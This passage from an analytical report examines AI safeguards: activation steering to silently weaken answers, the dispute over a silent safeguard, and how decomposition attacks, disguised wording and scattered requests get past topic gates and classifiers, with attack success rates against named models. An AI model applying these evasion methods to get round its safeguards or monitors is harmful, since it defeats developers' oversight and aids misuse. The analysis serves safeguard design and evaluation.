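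A steering vector has an entry for every dimension of the activations, and DSAS scales all of them equally. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also choose which dimensions to change. They discard dimensions whose values don't reliably distinguish unwanted text from other text. At each token, they then steer only the remaining dimensions whose current value is more typical of unwanted text. For dimension $d$, this gives

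$$h'_d = h_d + \alpha\, g(h)\, m_d(h)\, v_d$$

where $m_d(h)$ is 1 if the dimension passes both checks and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the other dimensions alone does less damage, so the developer can afford a higher dose. With the same limits on damage as in the DSAS tests, the toxicity rate of Gemma-3 4B fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS and to 0.48% with both methods.

The same researchers had less success at keeping models away from ordinary subjects such as clouds, babies and football. Within the damage limits, the best combination of methods only reduced mentions to 46% of their original rate on Gemma and 59% on Qwen-3. This experiment is closer to topic suppression than the toxicity test is, because it tried to suppress a subject rather than a tone. However, avoiding a subject is different from answering questions about it badly, and a developer who wants to weaken answers could accept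 more damage on flagged requests.

### Where steering is unreliable

The average effect of a steering vector can hide large differences between requests. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) found that some vectors worked well on certain inputs, worked poorly on others, and had the opposite of their intended effect on some. A later study of 36 datasets, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), found such reversals on 3% to 50% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

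This gives the safeguard a second source of leaks. Even when the gate catches a request, the vector may do nothing or even improve the answer. Suppose the gate catches 95% of restricted requests and steering works on 80% of those. Only 76% of restricted requests then get a weakened answer, though testing the gate alone would give a figure of 95%. Fallback doesn't have this problem, because every flagged request goes to the weaker model.

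Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors often transferred to new wording, but that for several concepts reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), their tests also showed that adding instructions for or against the behavior reduced the vectors' effect, and that vectors transferred best when the model already tended to behave in the intended way. This last result may be a problem for suppression, since a strong model has little tendency to fail at work it does well.

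More recent tests found better transfer but worse side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. When they switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the intended effect often survived, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question.

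They also found that side effects generally grew with the dose. Every steering method that brought out a chosen concept more strongly than a written instruction also caused more side effects. One of the stronger methods raised the score for expressing the concept by 1.3 points on a two-point scale, but lowered normalized scores for fluency, knowledge, safety and other qualities by an average of 0.12.

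Steering can also change behavior that seems unrelated to its target. *SteeringSafety* (Siu et al., 2025) found that steering refusal changed many other safety-related behaviors, and on Llama 3.1 8B these changes persisted even with conditional steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected all the others. The researchers first had to find a usable steering strength for each behavior, because too much steering produced degenerate text. Some directions didn't reliably change even their target behavior.

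Most of this matters less behind an accurate topic gate, because the side effects are limited to flagged requests, where the developer wants worse answers anyway. But strong steering is hard to hide. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. With DSAS, one steered continuation about a monkey eating bananas turned into fragments about text files, and a user would know at once that something was wrong. The same vector without DSAS also turned a story about an old man in a forest into a passage about programming, which shows what could happen to a harmless request flagged by mistake.

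A silent safeguard therefore needs a dose high enough to remove useful help but low enough to leave a plausible answer. Anthropic's early prototypes, which caused repeated reasoning failures, may have used too high a dose. The effect varies so much that there may be no single dose that works for every request.

### Making a model refuse and making it worse

Refusal is an easy target for steering. A model usually commits to refusing or helping in its first few words, and the rest of the answer follows. Good contrasting examples are also easy to write. Skill is harder to target because a task such as building a training pipeline takes hundreds of small decisions, which may not share a common direction in the activations.

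The right contrasting examples for skill aren't obvious. If the developer compares good code with bad code, the vector may capture untidy style and leave the underlying design intact. If the developer compares text about the restricted topic with other text, subtracting the vector may only change the subject, as in the banana example. Siu and colleagues found that steering hallucination, bias and refusal changed reasoning scores by less than 2%. That is useful for people who want to fix a model's behavior, but it also suggests that a vector built for another purpose won't lower skill much.

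The closest public evidence comes from unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never learned something. Many unlearning studies use WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A model that knows none of the material should score about 25% by guessing.

Some researchers have tried steering with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can often interpret. An attempt in 2024 pushed biology-related features to negative values whenever they activated. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that this did worse than retraining the model, and that a conditional version keeps more of the safe knowledge. The method in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) intervenes only if it classifies the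 whole sequence as restricted, which makes it a topic gate in the sense used here.

Steering without a gate can badly damage a model. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tried to make models forget facts about fictional authors that the models had learned in earlier training. When they applied a single vector to every request, a 1-billion-parameter model scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the single vector scored 0.10 to 0.16 lower than their gated method on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining useful, which runs from 0 to 1.

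The gated method is more elaborate. The researchers first sort the material to be suppressed into clusters of similar texts and store the model's average activations for each cluster. A small separate model compares every request with the clusters. If the request is close enough to any of them, the system combines the stored activations for those clusters and removes the part they share with ordinary text. The remaining direction, scaled to a suitable length, is $\hat v$. The system subtracts it and restores the original length of the activations:

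$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha \hat v \rVert}$$

Keeping the length constant matters because an unusual length can disrupt later layers. On Zephyr-7B, an open model, the method cut the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing. The MMLU score fell only slightly, from 58.9% to 58.1%. A well-known unlearning method that retrains the model did slightly worse on both.

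So gated steering can suppress a body of knowledge in a small model with little loss of performance on other subjects. But multiple-choice questions don't measure whether the model has become worse at long tasks. A model that fails a factual question about an exploit may still be able to debug one by running it and reading the error messages. These experiments also didn't test whether weakened answers would look normal to an expert, as they must for a silent safeguard to work.

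The method also relies on the small model to distinguish restricted text from ordinary text, which is probably harder in frontier AI development than in virology. A vector that suppressed knowledge of distributed training might also suppress knowledge of databases and networks. The user would then notice that the model had become bad at programming in general.

### What the other interventions leave behind

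Prompt modification is the simplest alternative. When the gate fires, the system adds an instruction the user doesn't see, such as a request to keep the answer general. The model keeps all its knowledge and only has to follow the instruction.

Turani and colleagues tested how much difference this makes by keeping their gate and replacing the steering with an instruction to refuse. They again used the facts about fictional authors and scored how much the model had forgotten, where a higher score means more forgetting. On two sets of facts, the scores were 0.13 and 0.14 with the instruction and 0.68 and 0.63 with steering. They also measured overlap with the correct answers, which was 0.80 and 0.72 with the instruction and 0.50 and 0.56 with steering. By that measure, even the steered model kept a good deal of the information.

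Yang and colleagues found that prompting compares well with steering, which seems to conflict with these results. However, they mostly asked models to bring a concept into their answers, which a cooperative model can easily do when told. Keeping a model from using what it knows is a different task. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for confining a model to one topic, and conditional steering beat a written instruction in most categories.

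With light fine-tuning, the developer trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and loads it only for flagged requests. This takes more work than finding a vector, but the developer can train on examples of the exact behavior it wants, including mediocre answers that read well. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr-7B to shift its activations in a random direction on dangerous topics, which lowered its WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 55.9%. They changed the model permanently, but a developer might get a similar effect from an adapter.

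The same study shows that fine-tuning can have side effects. When the researchers shifted the activations toward positive sentiment instead, the model lost a similar amount of dangerous knowledge, but the share of negative film reviews it classified correctly fell from 82.5% to 43.9%.

Fallback leaves the user with everything the weaker model can do, which is a drawback if that model is good, as Opus 4.8 is. But the result is predictable because the developer can test the weaker model in advance, and its answers will be coherent.

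None of these methods can take back what the model wrote before the gate fired. If the strong model has already written a sound plan, the weaker model in a fallback may be able to carry it out. Language models save time by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens and reusing them for later ones. Unless the system recomputes these results with the steering vector added, the rest of a steered answer still draws on unsteered results.

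| Intervention | What remains on a flagged request | If the gate fires partway through | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Varies with the dose and the request | Earlier text and stored results remain at full strength | Nothing, or garbled text at a high dose |
| Prompt modification | Most of the knowledge | The model can build on its earlier answer | Vaguer answers |
| Light fine-tuning | Whatever the training left intact | Much the same as steering | Possibly nothing |
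| Fallback | Everything the weaker model can do | The weaker model can build on the strong model's work | A notice, if the developer gives one |

If the gate catches only some parts of a task, the result depends on how much the weakened parts impair the whole. Suppose a hypothetical task has five hard steps, and the gate catches three. The full model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, the fallback model 60%, and a silently weakened model 30%. In one version, users can't tell whether a step has failed. In the other, they can test each step and retry any failed one once with another model that succeeds 60% of the time.

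| Share of tasks completed | Users can't test the steps | Users can test and retry |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 59% | 82% |
| Fallback on three steps | 17% | 55% |
| Silent weakening on three steps | 2% | 34% |

Strong silent weakening beats fallback in both cases, but its advantage falls from about eightfold to less than twofold when users can check the work. Users can easily tell when code crashes, but they might have to pay for a second large training run to find out that a choice made the first one slightly less efficient. Silent weakening should therefore protect best where mistakes are expensive to discover.

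### The dispute over silence

The main argument for a silent safeguard is that attackers can learn little from it. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a classifier's visible decisions can guide a search for inputs that get past it. If every request gets an answer, the attacker has to judge whether the answer is worse than it should be. That takes time and is harder for someone who has never seen the full model's answers on the same subject.

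How much protection this gives depends on how far the quality of the model's output is lowered. A rival AI company employs people who can judge code for training large models, and they would probably notice a severe drop. They might miss a slight drop, but they would also still get most of the capability. The safeguard is most useful when the drop is moderate, or on work that even experts find hard to evaluate.

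Suppression can also leave its own traces. In most of Turani and colleagues' tests for whether a model had seen a text before, the steered model predicted suppressed texts worse than texts it had never seen. Such tests need the model's probabilities for each word, which a chat app doesn't show. Still, the result suggests that a suppressed model may look different from one that lacks the knowledge.

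However, when users aren't told that an answer was weakened, the developer loses complaints that would help it correct false positives. People who get a weakened answer by mistake may blame themselves or the model's general quality. The safeguard could also expand over the years without anyone outside the company noticing.

The uncertainty affects far more people than the safeguard does. Anthropic expected the safeguard to limit 0.03% of traffic. If 1% of all requests involve machine learning, about 3% of those would get weakened answers, but the people who sent the other 97% would also have reason to wonder whether theirs were weakened. A researcher who followed the model's advice and saw an experiment fail couldn't rule out the safeguard as the cause.

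Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned," and that the best available model could no longer be trusted for work on building models. Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, but asked why it hadn't used them for AI research too. When Anthropic changed course, Lambert welcomed the decision but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

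Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. This objection would also apply to a visible gate on the same topic, but silence made it worse because outsiders couldn't check whether the safeguard was as narrow as Anthropic said.

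Silent weakening also makes outside testing less reliable. An evaluator who sees a low score on an AI development task can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard has hidden it. This could make the model look less dangerous than it is on one of the main things evaluators want to measure, its ability to speed up AI research. A company can fix this for selected evaluators by giving them the unrestricted model, but independent researchers who use the public version would still get misleading results. Visible fallback also lowers scores, but evaluators can count the affected tasks and report them separately.

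Anthropic didn't use silent safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do more direct harm, even though silence may make a safeguard harder to beat. One possible reason is that silent errors are also more dangerous in those fields. A doctor who gets a subtly wrong answer about a toxin, or an engineer who gets a faulty security patch, might act on it. If the request were visibly blocked, they would know to look elsewhere.

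When Anthropic reversed its decision, it called its choice of a silent safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why, according to the statement Willison reproduced. It did not say that the safeguard had failed or that its technical reasoning had been wrong. Anthropic accepted more false positives, and probably less resistance to probing, so that users would know when they were getting a weaker model.

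## Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

A gate that checks one request at a time can stop a project only if at least one of the user's requests looks restricted. Many dangerous projects depend largely on answers to questions that students and engineers ask every day, and a user who asks them separately may never send a request that breaks a rule. The harm comes from combining the answers, which the user does where the gate can't detect it.

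A decomposition attack may use only answers the developer is happy for the model to give. Training the model to resist jailbreaks doesn't help much, because that training targets answers the developer prohibits. Stricter blocking would also affect harmless users, who ask for the same pieces, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out.

The published tests measure how often models refuse the parts of a split task, or how often guard models (ready-made classifiers for screening requests to other models) flag them. None of the tests described here used a topic gate or steering, so they are only indirect evidence about topic-gated suppression.

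### How permitted answers add up

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt observed that many harmful tasks combine parts that are hard but harmless with parts that are easy but harmful. A strong model with safeguards will do the hard parts, and a weak model without safeguards can do the rest. In one test, the goal was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, although Claude wrote only ordinary code. Neither model alone succeeded in much more than 3% of cases, even when it worked through the parts one by one, so splitting the task helped little here without a second model.

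Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the attacker learns across all the answers, instead of checking whether any one answer is forbidden. Take a question whose answer the developer wants to keep from the attacker. Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer at the start, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability after reading the model's replies. The leakage is

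$$L = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

With natural logarithms, an attacker whose chance of being right rises from 10% to 90% gains about 2 units, while one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% gains only about 0.02, even though both probabilities rose ninefold. The difference comes from the factor in front of the logarithm, which is there because an attacker who is still almost certainly wrong isn't much of a danger.

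Glukhov and colleagues then proved that if a safeguard keeps the leakage from any single answer below $\epsilon$, $k$ answers can leak at most $k\epsilon$, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Ignoring that term, twenty answers that each leak 0.1 units could together leak 2 units, as much as the jump from 10% to 90%. A real attacker would probably get less than this maximum.

A developer can lower $\epsilon$ to account for many questions, but this also limits what honest users can learn. Glukhov and colleagues also proved a bound showing that, under any such safeguard, an honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is reasonably separate from the forbidden knowledge. In biology, what honest users want to know often overlaps with the forbidden knowledge.

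On WMDP questions that guard models had flagged as unsafe, splitting the task extracted more information than a common automated jailbreak and triggered the filters less often.

### Splitting hard biology questions

Brown and colleagues needed questions hard enough to show uplift, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful and then filtered the results.

| Stage | Questions left |
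|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 rewrites the questions | 4,800 |
| Three strong, compliant models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Safety-trained Claude models refuse | 1,227 |
| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five tries | 50 on biology, plus some on cybersecurity |

Answers here count as correct if strong models agree on them, and those models could all be making the same mistake. Still, the surviving questions seem to measure knowledge of biology. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP biology questions.

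In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B split each question, a strong model answered the parts, and Qwen then chose one of the listed options. An improved version of the attack used a copy of Qwen trained to split questions better. The attacker could send the strong model at most twelve requests per question. The table gives the share of the 50 biology questions that the attacker got right, with the best of four jailbreaks for comparison.

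| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split | Split, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

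GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, but splitting still raised its score from 1.3% to between 45% and 51%. Splitting added only a few points for o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. On several models, an ordinary jailbreak worked about as well as splitting or better. So splitting seems to matter most against models whose other defenses are good.

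All of these models are old now; the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. There were only 50 questions, so a different selection could also have changed any of the scores by several points.

The jump from 1.3% overstates the misuse uplift because GPT-5's refusals of direct questions counted as wrong answers, which put its score below chance. The weak model alone scored close to random guessing. If guessing gives about 25%, as on four-option questions like WMDP's, GPT-5 added roughly 20 to 26 points to the weak model's score, which is still a lot for a model that refused nearly every direct question.

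GPT-5 also refused many of the parts, answering 48.3% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. A safeguard can therefore block half of the parts and still let the attacker work out many of the answers, at least on multiple-choice questions.

However, accuracy fell when Brown and colleagues split WMDP questions that the strong model would have answered directly. So even if a gate misses every part, the attacker gets less than the full model would have given if asked directly. The gains were also smaller on cybersecurity questions than on biology questions.

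### How detectable the parts are

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell the parts of refused questions from the parts of ordinary WMDP questions, which models don't refuse. They measured detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split questions. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Defenders would rarely have examples that match the attacks so closely, so in practice they would probably score below 0.76 on split questions.

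They also built a stateful monitor, which judges each new request together with earlier ones from the same user. It keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious past requests and passes them to a classifier. With the retrained Llama Guard as the classifier, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, perhaps because spotting a plan across 30 requests takes more reasoning than judging one. The monitor still produced many more false positives when harmful requests made up a small share of an attacker's traffic.

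### Splitting work for agents

Multiple-choice questions don't test a model on carrying out a harmful task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents, models that carry out work with software tools. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine parts, six on average, for a total of 1,522.

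To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers showed each one to three guard models without the rest of the task. The guard models labeled 96.5% to 97.3% of the parts benign. On a sample of 150 parts, a human annotator agreed with each guard model in at least 94% of cases.

The agents received each part in a new conversation, so only their earlier changes to files and records carried over. The researchers counted a split task as refused if the agent refused any part, and as completed only if every required change was in place at the end.

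| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

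Splitting the tasks cut refusals from about nine in ten to at most one in six for every agent except Qwen3-Coder, which refused few tasks to begin with. The two most recent closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused split tasks most often and completed fewer of them than the older closed models. But refusals account for at most a third of any agent's failures on split tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues read the transcripts and attributed the two newer models' lower completion rates to overthinking.

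These results reflect rewording as well as splitting, since GPT-4o also had to phrase each part to look routine. The same is true of *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), which compared split tasks in benign wording with openly malicious requests. Every model gave more actionable help with the benign versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's average rating rose from 1.25 to 2.03.

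The uplift in DecompBench depends heavily on the baseline. A small Llama model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks, so Claude Opus 5 gives an uplift of 43 points over it. However, GLM-5.3, whose weights are freely available, completed more split tasks than either Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone able to run GLM-5.3 would have had no reason to use the other two for these tasks.

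### Whether a topic gate would catch the parts

Brown and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama 3 8B on several kinds of question and projected them onto a two-dimensional map, where similar activations tend to be close together. Jailbreak prompts fell near the questions that models refuse. The parts of split questions fell mostly near the harmless WMDP questions, and they looked more harmless as the number of parts grew.

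A harm gate using a probe trained to separate refused questions from answered ones would classify most of the parts as harmless, because their activations in this model lie on the harmless side. More training might help a little, as it did for Llama Guard, but there may be little signal to find.

A topic gate doesn't need signs of harm to flag a request. The harmless WMDP questions near the parts come from restricted fields, so a gate that restricts advanced biology would flag them for their subject. If the parts resemble these questions closely enough, the gate would flag the parts too, because splitting would have removed the signs of harm but not the subject.

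That is an inference, and nobody tested it in this study. The map is also limited for this purpose because it included no everyday requests, so the parts could land near refused or answered questions but not near requests about cooking or spreadsheets. They might be closer to ordinary science homework than to virology. A fairly simple direct test would be to run the parts through a topic classifier and count how many it flags.

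Whether splitting a task gets past the gate would depend on how wide the gate is. Fable 5's launch gate would probably have caught most parts of a split biology question, while the narrower gate Anthropic introduced in August would probably catch only the more specialized parts.

A topic gate would probably do badly on DecompBench because most of the task parts are routine work with databases, files and messages. Anthropic lists general IT, cloud administration and log analysis as benign uses that its cyber classifiers should allow, and it excludes fraud and social engineering from those classifiers' scope. A topic gate could catch the routine parts only by restricting office computing in general, and customers would not buy a model with that restriction.

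The case for topic gates therefore rests on tasks whose necessary parts belong to a recognizable subject, and it matters whether the hardest part is among them. Jones and colleagues' attack requires the hard part of a task to look harmless. If the hardest step in a pathogen project is plainly virology, a topic gate covers the help that the attacker can't get from a weak model.

### Six parts and a weaker answer

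Even a modest chance of catching each part can add up. Suppose a task has six parts and the gate flags each one independently with probability $f$. The chance that all six pass is

$$(1-f)^6$$

If a task is split into six parts and the gate flags each part independently 5% of the time, all six pass in 74% of cases. If it flags each part 30% of the time, all six pass in only 12%. The guard models in DecompBench flagged about 3% of parts. By the same calculation, all six parts would pass in 83% of tasks.

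Assuming that the gate flags each part independently favors the gate. All six parts come from the same project and usually from the same person, so whatever hides one part from the gate may hide the others. Suppose the gate flags 60% of parts in half of all tasks and none in the other half. The average flag rate is still 30%, but about 50% of tasks now pass without a flag, compared with 12% under independence.

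The effect of a flag also depends on the safeguard. If one flag leads the developer to close the account, the task may end there. Under suppression, the user still gets a weaker answer to the flagged part and can carry on. The table shows the size of this difference for a six-part task, using the success rates from the earlier five-step example. The full model succeeds on 90% of parts, a fallback model on 60% and a silently weakened model on 30%. All six parts must succeed, and the user can't check or retry them. Without a gate, the user completes 53% of tasks.

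| Chance of a flag on each part | All parts pass | Completed if one flag ends the task | Completed with fallback | Completed with silent weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| 30% | 12% | 6% | 28% | 14% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 14% | 2% |

If each part has a 30% chance of being flagged, the gate fires at least once in 88% of tasks, but users with a fallback model still complete 28% of tasks. The fallback model alone would complete 5%, so nearly half of the uplift over that model remains.

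The column in which one flag ends the task is also optimistic, because a user whose request is merely refused can take that part to another model. If that model is as good as the fallback, refusing gives the same result as using the fallback. To do better, the developer has to act on the account or the whole conversation.

No one appears to have measured how well weakened answers combine. The closest evidence comes from *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and had several models answer them. The same second model combined the answers each time, and a panel of four models judged which result would help an attacker more.

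| Model | Parts fully refused | Parts partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek | 11.1% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.2 withheld something more often than DeepSeek, yet its combined answers were still among the more useful ones, while DeepSeek's were comparatively harmless. Liao and colleagues think this is because a full refusal leaves almost nothing to combine, while a partial one can leave usable fragments. The two models also differ in ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusals, but it suggests that a safeguard that only removes parts of answers may do little against task splitting.

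In the same study, larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models generally produced more useful combined answers than smaller models in the same family, although some of the judges often disagreed with one another. This gives some reason to expect that handing flagged parts to a smaller model would reduce the harm.

Liao and colleagues also proved a bound that helps to show what weakening a single part might do. Let $R$ be the chance that the combined answers amount to something forbidden. Let $R^*$ be the same chance if the answers came from an ideal model that had learned its training data perfectly. For each part $i$, $\Delta_i$ measures how far the real model's answers fall short of the ideal. Then

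$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i}$$

With five parts and a shortfall of 0.02 on each, the right side is about 0.22. If an ideal model would give the attacker a 60% chance, the real model must give at least 38%. If a gate weakens the model so badly on one part that the shortfall there rises to 2, the right side goes just above 1. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound no longer guarantees the attacker anything. That one part could ruin the whole result, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

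A silently weakened answer may be wrong, and the attacker may build on it, whereas a partial refusal leaves out information but what remains is usually sound. An answer that makes the attacker less confident of the truth has negative leakage in Glukhov and colleagues' measure. Silent suppression could therefore do more damage to a split task than the evidence on partial refusals suggests, as long as the attacker doesn't notice the error.

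### Work that is hard to split

Splitting is easiest when the user can list all the parts in advance. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) proves that, in ordinary agent work, dividing a task among several agents reduces the earlier text they have to carry, provided that someone knows the whole path beforehand and divides it correctly. Exploit development and debugging a large training run rarely meet those conditions, because each result determines the next question.

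A user who splits such work must either copy the history into each new conversation, which creates more text for the gate to process, or leave it out and get advice from a model that has no record of what has already failed.

Separately written parts also have to fit together. *PARALLELPROMPT* (2025) studied splitting everyday requests into pieces that a system could process at the same time. For creative tasks such as inventing characters, 31% of prompts risked losing context that the pieces needed to share. Some tasks also failed when the pieces were put back together, even though every piece was fine. Creative writing differs from building a weapon, but a large program written in parts has much the same problem.

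DecompBench shows how errors build up in tasks whose steps depend on one another. In 57% of the 198 split tasks that GPT-5-mini attempted but couldn't complete, the first mistake came in the last third of the sequence. The late steps therefore seem harder. If every step were equally risky, first mistakes would cluster near the start, because an agent reaches the late steps only after getting through the early ones. In one task, the agent had to get information from three people in turn. It misread one reply, used the wrong value from then on, and reported success throughout.

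Completion rates didn't fall consistently as the number of parts rose from three to nine. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and even a nine-part task is short compared with ExploitBench, which lets a model work for up to 300 turns.

The last obstacle is combining the answers. This is easy in Brown and colleagues' test, where the weak model only has to pick an option from a list. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives less weight to output that an expert has to sort through, because the attacker then supplies the judgment the model was supposed to replace. The same reasoning applies to correct answers that only an expert could turn into a working procedure.

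The choice of combining model made a large difference in Jones and colleagues' tests. With Claude 3 Opus doing the hard part each time, Llama 2 13B finished 4% of the tasks and Llama 2 70B finished 43%. Free models have improved greatly since then, so combining the parts is probably a much smaller obstacle for software now, especially because an agent can run the combined program and fix what breaks. It should remain more of an obstacle in laboratory work, where a failed combination may waste weeks and give little indication of which part was wrong.

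## Renamed concepts and disguised wording

A model can answer one part of a split task without information about the part's purpose. With a disguised request, however, the model has to infer what the user means before it can give a useful answer. A disguise therefore works only if the main model can infer that meaning but the gate can't.

Such disguises are possible because a gate learns from examples how a topic usually looks. The main model was trained on far more text and can often follow a description that resembles none of those examples. If the gate doesn't recognize the topic in a description the main model can follow, the user gets the model's full help.

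The evidence comes from blocking classifiers and trained refusals. Nobody appears to have published a test of disguised requests against a gate that triggers steering. A disguise might help the requester even after such a gate fires, because steering vectors don't always transfer to new wording.

### Why the gate lags behind the model

A gate has to check all traffic, so developers usually build it from a small model. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded Claude Opus 4, a much larger model. The gap between the gate and the model it guards can also widen if a developer puts a stronger model behind the same classifier, because the new model will probably understand some descriptions that the old one would have misread.

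Training the gate on paraphrases, translations and known jailbreak styles closes part of the gap, but only for kinds of disguise that somebody has thought of. A more capable main model doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing safeguards, Davies reported that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. The time testers needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies credited to engineering effort, but testers eventually broke every system.

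Whether a disguise works also depends on what it hides. Anthropic warns that sophisticated groups make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. This hides only the purpose, so a gate that blocks all virology still blocks the request. To get past such a gate, the user has to hide the subject, which is probably harder to do without also confusing the main model. As Anthropic narrows its biology gate and lets more ordinary questions through, disguising the purpose becomes more useful again.

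### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested their prompt and answer classifiers with thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard on the developer's behalf. The two classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by about 23%.

Later testing at Anthropic found that users could hide a request from the prompt classifier by scattering it through a longer, harmless text. They could also get the model to answer in altered terms that looked harmless to a classifier applied only to the answer.

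The exchange classifier helps with both because it reads the answer together with the prompt. If the prompt sets up the altered terms, the classifier may be able to interpret the answer. A scattered request often becomes visible once the stronger model starts to reply, because that model has to put the pieces together. But the classifier still has to follow the disguise itself, and a scheme too difficult for a small model may remain too difficult even when it can see both the prompt and the answer.

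Cunningham and colleagues compared designs by asking red-teamers to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from the same model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

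| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

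The drop in compute is the clearest result. If the older pair in this comparison used about as much compute as the original system, the final version adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Its refusal rate is also well below the 2025 system's 0.38%, but the researchers' own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came from something other than the new design.

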